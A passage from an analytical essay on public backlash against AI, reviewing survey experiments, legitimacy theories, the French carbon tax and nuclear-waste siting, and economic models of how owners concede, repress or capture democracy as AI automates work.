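Battiston and colleagues write in their abstract that politicising AI reduces political mobilisation, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced speeches. The pessimistic speech, the kind an opponent of AI would give, had no significant overall effect on willingness to sign a petition. Their measure of polarisation, which is highest when equal numbers choose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions and nobody chooses the balanced one, fell after the optimistic and balanced speeches and rose very slightly after the pessimistic one.

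In the experiment, a speech against AI made more people want the government to act, but it did not make more people willing to act themselves. This gives some support to the view that the reaction will be weak, though it does not show that attacking AI backfires. The speech also did not steer people towards particular remedies, since all three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and tighter rules on big technology companies.

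Some groups did respond to the pessimistic speech. Willingness to sign a petition rose by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among those outside work, education and training. The second group made up a third of the sample, but only 7.4% of the sample was unemployed, so it probably includes many of the same pensioners. Among people in jobs highly exposed to AI, overall willingness to sign did not change significantly, but support for the pessimistic petition rose by 2.9 points. The researchers tested many subgroups, so chance could explain some of these results. If they are real, the people easiest to mobilise against AI include many who no longer work.

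About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, about 3%, did so on the website. The survey company allowed the link only at the end of the questionnaire, which may have reduced the number of signatures. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to speeches, so their results on mobilisation are based on what people said they would do.

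A 3% signing rate is low compared with stated intentions, but not compared with most political campaigns. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the population would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States alone. But far fewer people would come across such a petition without a researcher giving them the link.

### When warnings change minds

Other experiments have also found that people can worry more without wanting different policies. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, gave 2,440 American adults either no forecast or one in which AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Overall, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment but did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The nearer dates generally caused no more concern than 2060.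 With only about 600 people in each group, the study could have missed small effects.

Warnings about technology also win politicians fewer votes than warnings about other threats to workers. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, showed people in ten countries excerpts from candidates' speeches. The candidates promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. Some speeches added populist language, and some of those also appealed to ethnic nationalism. Support for protecting workers was lowest when the threat was technology. But all the versions appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology, so a candidate could gain from the issue if that group grew.

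Some experiments have found that workers do react to the threat of automation. Research described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) found that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and plan to join a union rather than learn new skills. Gallego and her co-authors found that the minority who were worried about technology did want to slow it down. Battiston and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Massimo Anelli and co-authors, who showed workers videos of AI doing the main task of their occupation. The videos raised support for a tax on automation and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

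The difference may lie in how real the threat seems. When a forecast covers the whole economy, people can assume that others will lose. Even knowing their own risk may not be enough, since Heinrich and Witko, in *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences*, found that knowing this made little difference to which candidates Americans supported. Watching software do your own job is harder to dismiss. If this explanation is right, reactions in most experiments could have been weak because workers had not yet seen AI do their work.

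### Whether findings from before 2026 still hold

Most of this evidence predates AI's rise as an election issue. Wu's survey data come from 2016, Zhang's experiments were finished by 2019, and Battiston and colleagues completed their main survey just before the 2024 presidential election. AI and automation were then almost absent from party platforms and leaders' Facebook posts. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters in the 2026 midterms opposed new data centres in their communities. The politics of AI and work had also become a large enough subject for *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) to study it across 33 parliaments.

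Wu's reasons for expecting politicians to leave technology alone have also weakened. She wrote that no prominent politician had presented automation as a conflict between "us" and "them", but Sanders and Bannon now do that when they attack AI's "oligarchs". She thought technology lacked an easy remedy, but a ban on new data centres is as simple to explain as a border wall. The owners of AI companies are also richer and better known than the makers of factory robots were. The pessimistic speech in the Battiston experiment mentioned tycoons without much effect, but it gave them only one sentence, and the speaker promised nothing that would cost them money.

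Reading a speech is also a much weaker experience than losing a job. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the speeches no longer had any detectable effect on their policy preferences. People who lose their jobs will not forget it so quickly. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the real backlash has not started, and cites Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. At that level, millions of people would no longer be unsure whether they had lost out.

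There are early signs that expected job losses affect how people see politics. *What is Work For?* surveyed 8,234 adults in four countries and found that those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the system "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for the pay. This too is a correlation, and people who already distrust the system may expect the worst from AI.

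The weakness of survey treatments can also count against the backlash view. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) argue that asking people to imagine losing their jobs can produce answers that don't carry over to real behaviour. They point to Andrew Yang, who built his 2020 presidential campaign around technological unemployment and failed to win broad support. In the Battiston experiment, the effects of the optimistic and balanced speeches on willingness to sign roughly doubled among people who had read the speeches carefully, but the pessimistic speech still did not mobilise them. A real loss might still turn worry into action.

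Defenders of the view can also accept that AI has become a prominent issue but doubt that it will decide elections. Voters can oppose a data centre and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues*, reports that NBC's exit polls in November 2026 found voters were most concerned with economic issues. Some people who lose out from AI may not vote at all. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, found that turnout fell in counties more exposed to industrial robots, but not in those more exposed to imports.

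This reply is weaker than it appears, because "economics" can include an electricity bill that a voter blames on a data centre, or a son's inability to find his first office job. A backlash also doesn't have to move votes between parties. If candidates of both parties promise to restrict AI, the issue may barely affect who wins, but the industry faces stricter laws either way.

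## The view that people object to having no say

Some writers think that people care more about power than about who gains or loses money from AI. In their view, a few companies decided to change how everyone else works, studies and deals with officials without asking anyone first, and people would resent that even if the change left them better off.

The best-known scenes took place at university graduations in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that graduates in Florida cheered when a property executive remarked that AI "was not a factor in our lives" a few years ago, then jeered when she praised what it could do now. When students in Tennessee booed the music executive Scott Borchetta, he answered, "Deal with it." In *Of Course They Booed*, Watters interprets the speakers' message as being that the future was already written and that the students had no choice and no agency. The students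 may also have been worried about finding work, and we can't tell from a video of people booing which concern prompted it.

### Scharpf on input and output legitimacy

The distinction between input and output legitimacy comes from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he explained it with Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy is government by the people, which means that binding decisions come from what citizens want, so they obey themselves when they obey the law. Output legitimacy is government for the people, which means that decisions serve the common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Either argument for legitimacy has to be strong enough to make people feel they ought to obey a decision they dislike.

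Output legitimacy, as Scharpf defined it, requires both good results and courts, rights and elections that stop officials from using their power to benefit themselves and their clients. People could therefore reject AI that raises their incomes if they think its owners are accountable to nobody.

Scharpf wrote about governments, which can force people to comply. AI companies can't pass laws, and nobody has a duty to obey them. But a job applicant can hardly avoid AI if every employer in her field uses it to screen applications, so his theory can be applied to AI companies with some caution. Hardly anyone outside these companies had a say in whether to build AI. Whether people accept it therefore depends almost entirely on its results, and if these disappoint, its defenders can't say that the public chose it. Something similar happened with the euro, which experts did much to design. In a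 2012 paper on the euro crisis, Scharpf argued that monetary union had failed to deliver output legitimacy and that the crisis was destroying member states' ability to justify European power to their citizens.

Scharpf's main concern in 1998 was the global economy. When companies and capital can leave, governments compete to keep them and voters' wishes count for less. He expected some voters to stop voting and others to turn to radical parties. Opponents of AI regulation often argue that restrictions would only push development abroad. Even if they are right, voters who hear this learn that their vote makes little difference.

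### Tyler on fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people accept decisions that go against them. Tyler (2006), in *Why people obey the law*, concluded that people obey mainly because they see the authorities as legitimate, and much less because they fear punishment. What makes an authority legitimate in their eyes is largely how it treats them. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, list four parts of a fair procedure:

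- voice, or the chance to put one's case before the decision
- neutrality, or applying the same rules to everyone
- trust that the decision-maker means well
- respect in how officials treat people

Fair procedure matters most to people who lose from a decision. People generally support a decision more when it benefits them, but research summarised in *High procedural fairness* found that this link is weaker when they think the procedure was fair. Hostility to AI should therefore be greatest among people who lose from it without being consulted. An accountant whose firm asked staff how to introduce AI should be less resentful if their bonus shrinks than an accountant who learned of the change from a press release. If so, calling money secondary is misleading, because losing it makes people care how the decision was made.

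Scharpf and Tyler set different standards for having a say. For Scharpf, citizens' wishes have to shape the decision. Tyler's concept of voice requires only that someone listens sincerely, so a hearing that changed nothing could still calm people who believed the officials were acting in good faith. Much of Tyler's evidence comes from courts and the police, where people meet whoever decides their case. Few people will ever meet anyone who decides what an AI company builds, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to AI.

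Tyler and Mentovich also warn that rewards and punishments can crowd out people's own reasons for cooperating. A payment to people who lose from AI might therefore do harm if it looked like a bribe.

### Sun's account of AI populism

The journalist Jasmine Sun applied these ideas most directly to AI, though she did not frame them in terms of legitimacy. Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, defines AI populism as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public to lay off workers and watch the population. To them, it doesn't matter whether they find ChatGPT useful or whether driverless taxis are a little safer.

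Sun was writing in April 2026, days after two separate attacks on Sam Altman's home, one with a Molotov cocktail and one with gunfire. Someone had also fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre. When Gibson told a planning meeting that the project would create 300 jobs, the audience kept booing. Sun's friends in the AI industry complained to her that bans on data centres only move construction elsewhere. She thought they were probably right but had missed the point, because people with no influence over AI "grasp at whatever leverage they can get".

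Sun's evidence comes from meetings with campaigners and policymakers in Washington, and she does not estimate how many people hold this worldview. Polls give her some support. According to *Artificial Debates*, an essay on the politics of AI, about half of Americans now use AI, yet the share who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025. But in the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, people who received help from AI became less keen to limit it, so usefulness does matter to some people. *Artificial Debates* also cites a British survey in which 83% of one of the most worried groups were concerned about AI, but only 31% had ever used it. They may oppose AI because they don't know what it could do for them, rather than because they know and don't care.

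Sun describes a grievance about power, but the remedy she proposes is largely money. She calls for a "grand bargain" that redistributes AI's gains. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, she said that people would keep finding outlets for their anger until they felt they would share in those gains. She also quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people's attitudes to a technology depend on what it does to their incomes. Weavers fought the power loom because it replaced them, while the telescope threatened hardly anyone's living.

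The technology writer Brian Merchant doubts that AI populism is separate from populism in general. His essay *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (Merchant, 2026) responds to students booing a graduation speaker. In a passage quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, he writes that people see AI as "an extension of an already inequitable system" and that AI populism is "really just" populism. He thinks the students understood that AI was closing off their futures in an economy that already disadvantaged them. *A Seat on the Rocket Ship*, which discusses his essay, cites a survey by the education company Cengage in which 30% of the previous year's graduates had found full-time work, down from 41% the year before.

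If Sun is right, giving the public real control over AI could calm people. On Merchant's account it would do little, because it would not change rents, student debt or the rest of the job market.

### The French carbon tax

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The government had raised it to €44.60 by 2018 and planned to reach €86.20 by 2022. Economists widely favour such taxes because they make polluters pay for the damage they do. But most of the extra revenue went into the general budget, and households saw only higher prices for petrol and heating. In November 2018, after a huge online petition against fuel prices, hundreds of thousands of people in yellow safety vests occupied roundabouts and motorway tolls, and protesters marched in Paris every Saturday. Their complaints soon extended from the cost of living to the country's elites and institutions,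 and the government froze the tax.

Many of the protesters were right that the tax was costing them money. *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) reports a survey that tested whether people would have accepted a fairer version. In February and March 2019, a representative sample of 3,002 people in France were asked about a further rise of €50 per tonne, which would add 11 cents to a litre of petrol and 13% to gas bills. Under the proposal, the government would return all the money by paying each adult €110 a year. Rich households burn more fuel than poor ones, so equal payments would leave most people, and especially the poor, better off.

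Douenne and Fabre estimated from official data on household spending that 70% of households would gain, but only 14% of respondents thought that theirs would. The average household would gain €24 a year per person (counting children and additional adults as less than one), while the average respondent expected to lose €89. About 17% of respondents thought the tax would reduce pollution and help fight climate change. The plan was approved by 10% and rejected by 70%.

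The researchers then told about two-thirds of the sample whether a household like theirs would gain or lose. They based each prediction on the respondent's heating, home and car, and said that these predictions were correct five times out of six. The table shows how many people agreed with the prediction afterwards, as Douenne and Fabre reported in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, the published version of the study.

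| What people expected at first | Agreed when the prediction was a gain | Agreed when the prediction was a loss |
|---|---|---|
| To gain | 79% | 81% |
| No effect | 22% | 46% |
| To lose | 12% | 94% |

Of the people who wrongly expected to lose, 12% changed to expecting a gain and 18% to expecting no effect, while the other 70% still expected to lose. Bad news was far more persuasive. Of those who had expected to gain, 81% accepted that they would lose. That figure is based on only about 34 people, judging by the survey's proportions, but people who had expected no effect also believed bad news about twice as often as good news.

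Rivers, Woerman and Yassin reanalysed the data in 2023. In their comment, *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion (2022)*, they confirm that the predictions changed some minds. Near the break-even point, people told they would gain were roughly 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to believe they would not lose. The researchers urge caution about a further finding that yellow vest supporters were especially hard to convince.

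People may disbelieve good news out of stubbornness, but Douenne and Fabre say that the pattern also fits distrust or uncertainty. The French had just paid a rising tax for four years without receiving a dividend, and the survey introduced the new plan with the words "The government studies". Someone who doubted that the €110 would arrive had good reason to expect a loss, even if the researchers' calculations were accurate. Tyler and Mentovich describe the same problem in public health, where people who doubt an authority's motives may ignore advice that would benefit them.

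The French case supports the view only in part. Douenne and Fabre also tested versions of the plan that paid the dividend only to people below a certain income, and varied at random whether people near the limit qualified. This let them estimate what people would do if they were sure of the money. They report that believing one would gain raised the chance of accepting the tax by 50 points, and believing that it would cut emissions raised it by 40. So people cared a good deal about money, but an official promise of it was not enough to persuade them. The survey also came at an unusually bad moment, since polls before and after the protests found that about half the French accepted an unspecified rise in the carbon tax. Every version of the plan came from the government, and no respondent was told that citizens had helped to write it, so the study cannot show whether having a say would have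 made a difference.

### Burying nuclear waste with and without consent

Nuclear waste allows a more direct comparison, because some governments have asked local communities for consent to bury it nearby and others have not. In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada objected, and in 2002 its governor formally vetoed the project, but Congress overrode him. The state kept fighting until the Obama administration abandoned the plan in 2010, and Yucca Mountain has never received any waste.

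Finland gave local councils a veto that the national government could not override. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a nuclear waste repository, and Finland has since built it there. The veto was not the only difference from Nevada, which had no nuclear plants and a powerful senator who opposed the site, while Eurajoki already had a nuclear power station that brought jobs and tax revenue. But the veto let a council look into the idea without committing itself, whereas Nevada could refuse only by obstructing the project.

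A Swiss study suggests that money cannot simply replace consent. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in and around the village of Wolfenschiessen, a possible site for a waste repository. About half said they would accept it. When the interviewers offered every resident yearly compensation, only about a quarter did. Many seem to have been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty but not for payment. The offer may also have made some suspect that the site was dangerous.

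### Experts, the public and trust

AI experts are much more positive about AI than the American public. *Artificial Debates* reports a Pew Research Center study that asked both groups the same questions. In it, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public, and 76% of experts expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The gap alone is weak evidence about consent, since experts may be more enthusiastic simply because they earn their living from AI.

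The agreement between the two groups is more telling. In the same Pew study, carried out in 2024, over half of both the experts and the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and most of both groups had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. The experts' views are probably not because of ignorance of the technology.

Trust in the companies is low and falling among the young. According to ZNetwork, a left-wing site, a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that 41% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 29% a year earlier. Among Americans of all ages, 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31%, and 9% thought it did more good than harm. In the British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and 10% had confidence in voluntary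 industry guidelines.

*Artificial Debates* blames the companies for trying to win over decision-makers while nobody made the case for AI to the public. It argues that when a populist asks why anyone is building something so dangerous, the only answer the public has heard is that AI is inevitable. By Tyler's standards, that is about the worst answer possible, because it implies that people's opinions cannot matter.

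### An experiment on AI in government

People can welcome what AI does for them and still feel that they have lost control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), 1,198 people in the United Kingdom each read three short descriptions of public services, covering tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some versions officials did the work, and in others AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. A further set mentioned the same benefits but added that the state would come to depend on AI, that citizens would struggle to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

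When the text described AI as bringing benefits and mentioned no drawback, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. But people also agreed more strongly that they were losing control over important decisions, by 0.36 points from an average of 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 7. In Scharpf's terms, AI improved the government's output while weakening people's sense that they had any input.

The drawbacks had a much larger effect. People's feeling of lost control rose to about 5.4 whichever drawback they read about, and their trust fell below its level for services run by officials. Between 66% and 71% of these readers wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", in which a government introduces AI because it works, then loses public support as people learn what they have given up.

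Some of the effect may come from the wording, since a paragraph of bad news about almost any reform would lower people's opinion of it. Wording is a less likely explanation for the small loss of control in the favourable version, because that text described only benefits. The gain in trust was larger than the loss of control, so a government that cared only about trust would still benefit, at least until people heard about the drawbacks. The experiment shows that AI lowers people's sense of control, but it doesn't show that having a say would restore it, because no version let citizens vote on the system or reject it.

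### Distrust with economic roots

The public had no say in the adoption of the internet either, yet most people liked it at first. *Artificial Debates* cites polls in which 65% of Americans said in 2000 that digital technology made the world a better place. By 2013 the figure was 51%, and by 2022, 64% thought social media had been bad for democracy. The public had no more say in 2000 than in 2022, so a lack of say cannot by itself explain why opinion turned. It more likely turned because the results were bad, or because more people came to believe they were.

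China poses a similar difficulty. Its citizens have far less say over their government than Americans do, but according to *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* they are much more optimistic about AI, because they trust their leaders to keep raising living standards as they have since 1979. The essay offers no evidence for this explanation, and people in an authoritarian state may be guarded with pollsters. If the explanation is correct, though, good results can lead people to accept AI without having a say in it. The essay argues that the reverse has happened in English-speaking countries, where four decades of stagnant wages and increasingly unaffordable housing have left people unwilling to believe elites who promise to share the gains. The Atlantic similarly warns the technology industry that better messaging will not end the backlash.

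If past losses caused the distrust, the complaint about having no say may be a symptom of an economic grievance. A defender of the view could answer that workers lost out partly because they had no say. A trade union, for instance, gives its members a voice at work and also wins them higher pay, so when unions decline, people lose both. Surveys taken after the event can't easily separate the effects of the two. Doing so would require comparing places with similar economic histories, only some of which had a real choice about AI.

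### When people refuse

Asking people also gives them the chance to refuse. Voters in Nidwalden, the Swiss canton that includes Wolfenschiessen, rejected the waste repository in 1995 and again in 2002, despite years of public debate. The result met Scharpf's standard because it followed what citizens wanted, but the engineers still had to put the waste somewhere. An AI company that supports consultation in the hope of winning approval may also be refused, and if it then goes ahead anyway, people will probably trust it less than if it had never asked.

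It is also unclear who should decide about AI. Nuclear waste has to be stored in a particular place, so there is a council or canton to ask. A town can likewise vote on a data centre, but the AI running there may take over the work of office workers a thousand miles away, who have no vote in the town. Scharpf thought that democratic legitimacy depends on a match between those who decide and those who live with the decision. Even a national vote on AI would leave out most of the people AI affects.

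## The view that the public may become too weak to push back

In the past, owners needed workers and governments needed taxpayers, which gave ordinary people leverage over both. Some economists and AI researchers think AI could take this leverage away, so that people who want to push back against AI find they can't. They worry less about a backlash that goes too far than about one that changes nothing, in a country where people still vote but owners keep most of the gains and write most of the rules.

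### Sharing under threat

The best-known theory of why powerful people give anything up is in Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), which describes a country where a rich elite holds power and a poor majority can threaten revolution. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it will share income or give the majority the vote to prevent one. It makes these concessions when it expects to lose more from a revolt than from conceding.

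Suppose a successful revolt would cost the owners of capital 60 units of wealth, and a revolt has a 0.3 chance of success. The owners' expected loss from a revolt is 0.3 × 60 = 18, so they will concede up to 18 to prevent one. Now suppose AI helps the police find organisers early, and the chance of success falls to 0.1. The expected loss falls to 6, so the owners will concede at most 6, a third of the earlier limit, even if the public is just as angry.

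These are upper limits, and owners will offer only what it takes to keep people at home. AI could also increase what owners stand to lose, as in the last row of the table.

| | Owners' loss if a revolt succeeds | Chance of success | Most they will concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 0.3 | 18 |
| AI makes revolt harder | 60 | 0.1 | 6 |
| AI also makes owners three times richer | 180 | 0.1 | 18 |

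In that case owners will concede 18, as they would have before AI, but that is now only 10% of what they have at stake, down from 30%.

Owners can also pay to repress the public by force. Robinson and Acemoglu (2005) argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* that elites may have to accept democracy when repression costs too much and nobody believes their promises. If repression cost 10 and always worked, the owners in the example would prefer it to any concession above 10. They might then repress a public strong enough to demand 18 but buy off a weaker one for 6.

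### Why a promise may not be enough

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the majority can threaten revolution mainly in bad times such as recessions, when people have less to lose. The elite can promise them money, but everyone knows it can stop paying once the economy recovers and it has less reason to continue. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because the vote is harder to take back.

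The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explained this with a simpler model when it awarded the prize. As an illustration, suppose each person can earn 100 in the open economy, or 80 in an informal one where the elite can take only a quarter. People expect the elite to take whatever it can, so they work informally and keep 60. If a revolution would destroy 30% of the economy, it would leave everyone, including the elite, with 70, so the majority would revolt. The elite would keep 100 in a democracy, so it gives people the vote. If a revolution would destroy half the economy, it would leave people with only 50, so they put up with 60 and the elite stays in charge.

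The result changes if the elite can sign an enforceable contract. The elite could then promise low taxes, people would return to the open economy, and the two sides could split the extra income. In the Academy's model, an elite that can make binding promises never gives up power, and democracy comes about because nobody trusts the elite to share without it.

Germany's government created a basic welfare state in the 1880s without extending the vote. The Academy suggests that promises of welfare become believable when the poor are well organised and threaten revolt often, because the elite then has to keep paying.

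Promises to share the gains from AI are harder to trust if the threat of revolt is likely to fall. If owners face a 0.3 chance of revolt today and a 0.1 chance in ten years, they could sincerely promise 18 a year now but have no reason to pay more than 6 by then. OpenAI's proposed social contract and the pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their wealth both have this weakness, because the people making the offers may face less pressure later. Those who want the public to own part of the AI industry hope that shares would be harder to take back.

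### What the theory leaves out

Real owners don't act as a single group. Each would like the others to pay for social peace, so they may concede less in total than would suit them collectively. They may also concede more than the sums imply, because they think it fair or because they need customers. And if people mainly resent having no say, conceding 18 might not bring peace at all.

A larger difficulty is that people in rich democracies already have the vote, so owners there don't have to decide whether to grant it, but they may try to weaken its effect. Acemoglu and Robinson's later work, which the Academy summarises, separates the power that people hold by law from the power they get from money, organisation or force. A group that loses legal power has reason to build up the other kind. After the American Civil War, former slaves in the South gained the vote, but planters kept their system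 of low-paid plantation labour through violence, limits on workers' movement and, eventually, laws that took the vote away. The economists call a democracy that a small elite controls in this way "captured".

The historical evidence partly supports the theory. The Academy cites a study of about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, which found conflict between rich and poor in more than half. Another study recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and found that unrest abroad made governments more likely to extend the vote at home. The political scientist Daniel Treisman is more sceptical. Popular protest came before at least three-quarters of the 270 episodes of democratisation he examined, but he thinks elites deliberately chose democracy in only a third, and made mistakes and lost control in the rest. The Academy objects that he defined mistakes too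 broadly. All these studies examine how people win the vote, though, and provide little evidence about how much influence it gives them afterwards.

### Automation and repression

Acemoglu has since added automation to the theory. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, assume that automation shifts income from workers to owners and so gives workers more reason to revolt. A revolt succeeds if enough of them join, and nobody knows exactly how many that is. The chance that the existing order survives is

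*P* = (1/*β*) × (*s*_L / *s*_K)

where *s*_L and *s*_K are the labour and capital shares of income and *β* measures how much rebels hope to gain. If *β* is 2, the order has a 75% chance of surviving when workers receive 60% of income, but only 50% when they receive half. Automation therefore makes a successful revolt more likely, whereas in the example above AI made it less likely. Both effects are possible at once, since AI could give people more reason to revolt and less chance of succeeding.

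A government that serves the owners can limit automation, share income or repress workers. Sharing becomes more expensive as automation advances, because the government has a wider gap to make up, while repression costs a fixed share of output however far automation has gone. Rulers therefore tend to switch from sharing to repression as the economy accumulates capital and automates. They keep sharing only if the threat of revolt is so weak that a small payment is enough.

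Acemoglu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a democracy that taxes owners. In an economy with a very large stock of capital, owners would support a coup if the tax rate was higher than

1 − (1 − *χ*)(1 − *R*)

where *R* is the share of output that repression costs and *χ* is the chance that it fails. With the values behind one of the paper's graphs (0.65 and 0.05), owners would tolerate taxes of up to about 67%. The researchers note that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper. If it cut *R* to 0.3, the limit would fall to about 34%, which is less than several European countries already collect as a share of GDP.

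No country spends close to 65% of its output on repression, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. The model also has only two classes, and its owners can agree on a coup without conflict among themselves. It omits lobbying and campaign money, which the researchers say might make a coup unnecessary. They also cite historical cases with opposite outcomes. When Mexican miners feared losing their work, the state repressed them, while the American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners.

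### How AI could weaken the public

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public could lose influence gradually, even if no AI system or person set out to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well, it argues, partly because they could not run without human participation. If AI replaces employees, officials and artists, those in charge will have less need to keep people content. People who have lost influence over the economy will also find it harder to defend their influence over the state.

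Work is the clearest example. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, points out that twentieth-century companies benefited from public spending on schools and health because they needed a large, trained workforce. He argues that if AI companies need only a fraction of the population, they may resist paying for the rest. Workers also can't win much by going on strike if nobody needs their labor.

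Strikes still work in some industries. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell describes how Hollywood writers won limits on AI in 2023 after almost five months on strike, and how American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Their employers could not yet manage without them. With US unemployment still low in 2026, most employers still need their workers, so this part of the argument is mainly a forecast. But workers have been losing bargaining power for other reasons. According to Boix, about a third of American workers belonged to a union just after the Second World War, and around a tenth did when he wrote.

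Governments also depend on workers for revenue. Dorrell writes that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024, and 46% in the UK. If a quarter of all pay disappeared and these taxes fell in proportion, the US government would lose about 17% of its revenue just as more people needed its help. It could tax AI companies instead, but it would then depend on a few firms that might threaten to leave. Such taxes can also be expensive for households. Dorrell cites research at the International Monetary Fund which estimated that a 15% tax on capital income in the UK would reduce household income by more than twice the amount it raised.

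Oil states are a warning, because rulers who get their revenue from a few oil wells have little need to win taxpayers' consent. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is. A country may be able to rely on revenue from AI companies without being controlled by them if it builds strong institutions before it depends on that revenue.

AI companies could also weaken the public through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. In 2021, Boix expected AI to consist largely of know-how that owners could take anywhere, which would give them less reason to fear voters. But AI turned out to need enormous data centres. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's computing needs have concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets, which gives technology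 companies a stronger interest in capturing regulators. A company can't move a data centre abroad when voters elect a hostile government. Data centres also give the public some leverage, because a county can block a building much more easily than it can stop an algorithm.

Rich Americans have become more important to politicians. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of households gave 10–15% of all contributions to federal election campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. Their donations once roughly matched those of trade unions, but were four times as large by 2012. Pro-AI groups now fund candidates too. But donations are weak evidence of control, because donors often choose politicians who already agree with them. Money also probably buys less influence on an issue that voters are watching closely.

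Capture and backlash can also occur together. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) expect inequality caused by AI to threaten democracy through both the influence of elites and public discontent. They also suggest that improvement could reinforce itself, because measures to strengthen democratic processes could reduce inequality and so have larger benefits than they first appear to.

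AI could also make opponents easier to find. Boix notes that authoritarian rulers usually can't tell sincere supporters from people who are pretending. With better information, they can arrest a few organisers, which takes less effort than punishing whole crowds and provokes less anger. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017. Boix found little evidence that digital technology had helped movements bring democracy to authoritarian countries, so he thinks AI mostly favours whoever is already in power. In established democracies, he expects laws and a strong civil society to prevent the worst abuses.

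### Votes still count

Boix thinks a full democratic crisis is unlikely in rich countries because workers who lose their jobs keep their votes. Politicians who want to be re-elected have to respond when an economic change hurts many voters, whether by paying for retraining or restricting the technology. If their response works, it eases the conflict before it threatens democracy. Free Systems expects voters in a jobless boom to be furious about being shut out of it and thinks they "may well stop the boom from arriving at all".

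Elections also make the revolt example look too gloomy. Voting takes little effort or risk, and surveillance cameras don't make a secret ballot any less effective. Voters may have a much better chance of imposing a tax than a crowd has of seizing the factories. But Boix attaches two conditions: the shock must not be too sudden or too large, and politicians must still answer to the public. Those who fear capture doubt that the second condition will hold.

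### The cost of sharing in a richer economy

Growth could make owners more willing to share. In the earlier example of an economy that grows from 100 to 150, owners' income rises from 40 to 82.5. A payment of 10 to workers would have cost owners a quarter of their income before the growth, but would cost about an eighth after it. Boix adds that the richer people are, the less an extra dollar matters to them, so wealthy people in a rich country should mind high taxes less.

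Acemoglu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because in their model automation also increases the amount that owners have to share. Who is right depends on what would satisfy workers. In the example, workers already earn more than before, and if that is enough for them, owners need not pay anything. If workers want their old 60% share back, owners must give up 22.5, or 27% of their income. They would still have 60, which is 50% more than they started with. Owners could afford to share in either case, but they may not be willing to pay if they think workers can't make them.

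The historical record seems to support Boix. He counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500, a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in countries above $10,000. He also cites research which found that inequality no longer threatened democracy in highly developed countries. But he acknowledges that rich countries in the twentieth century were also fairly equal, so equality rather than wealth may have protected their democracies.

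### Inequality and the erosion of democracy

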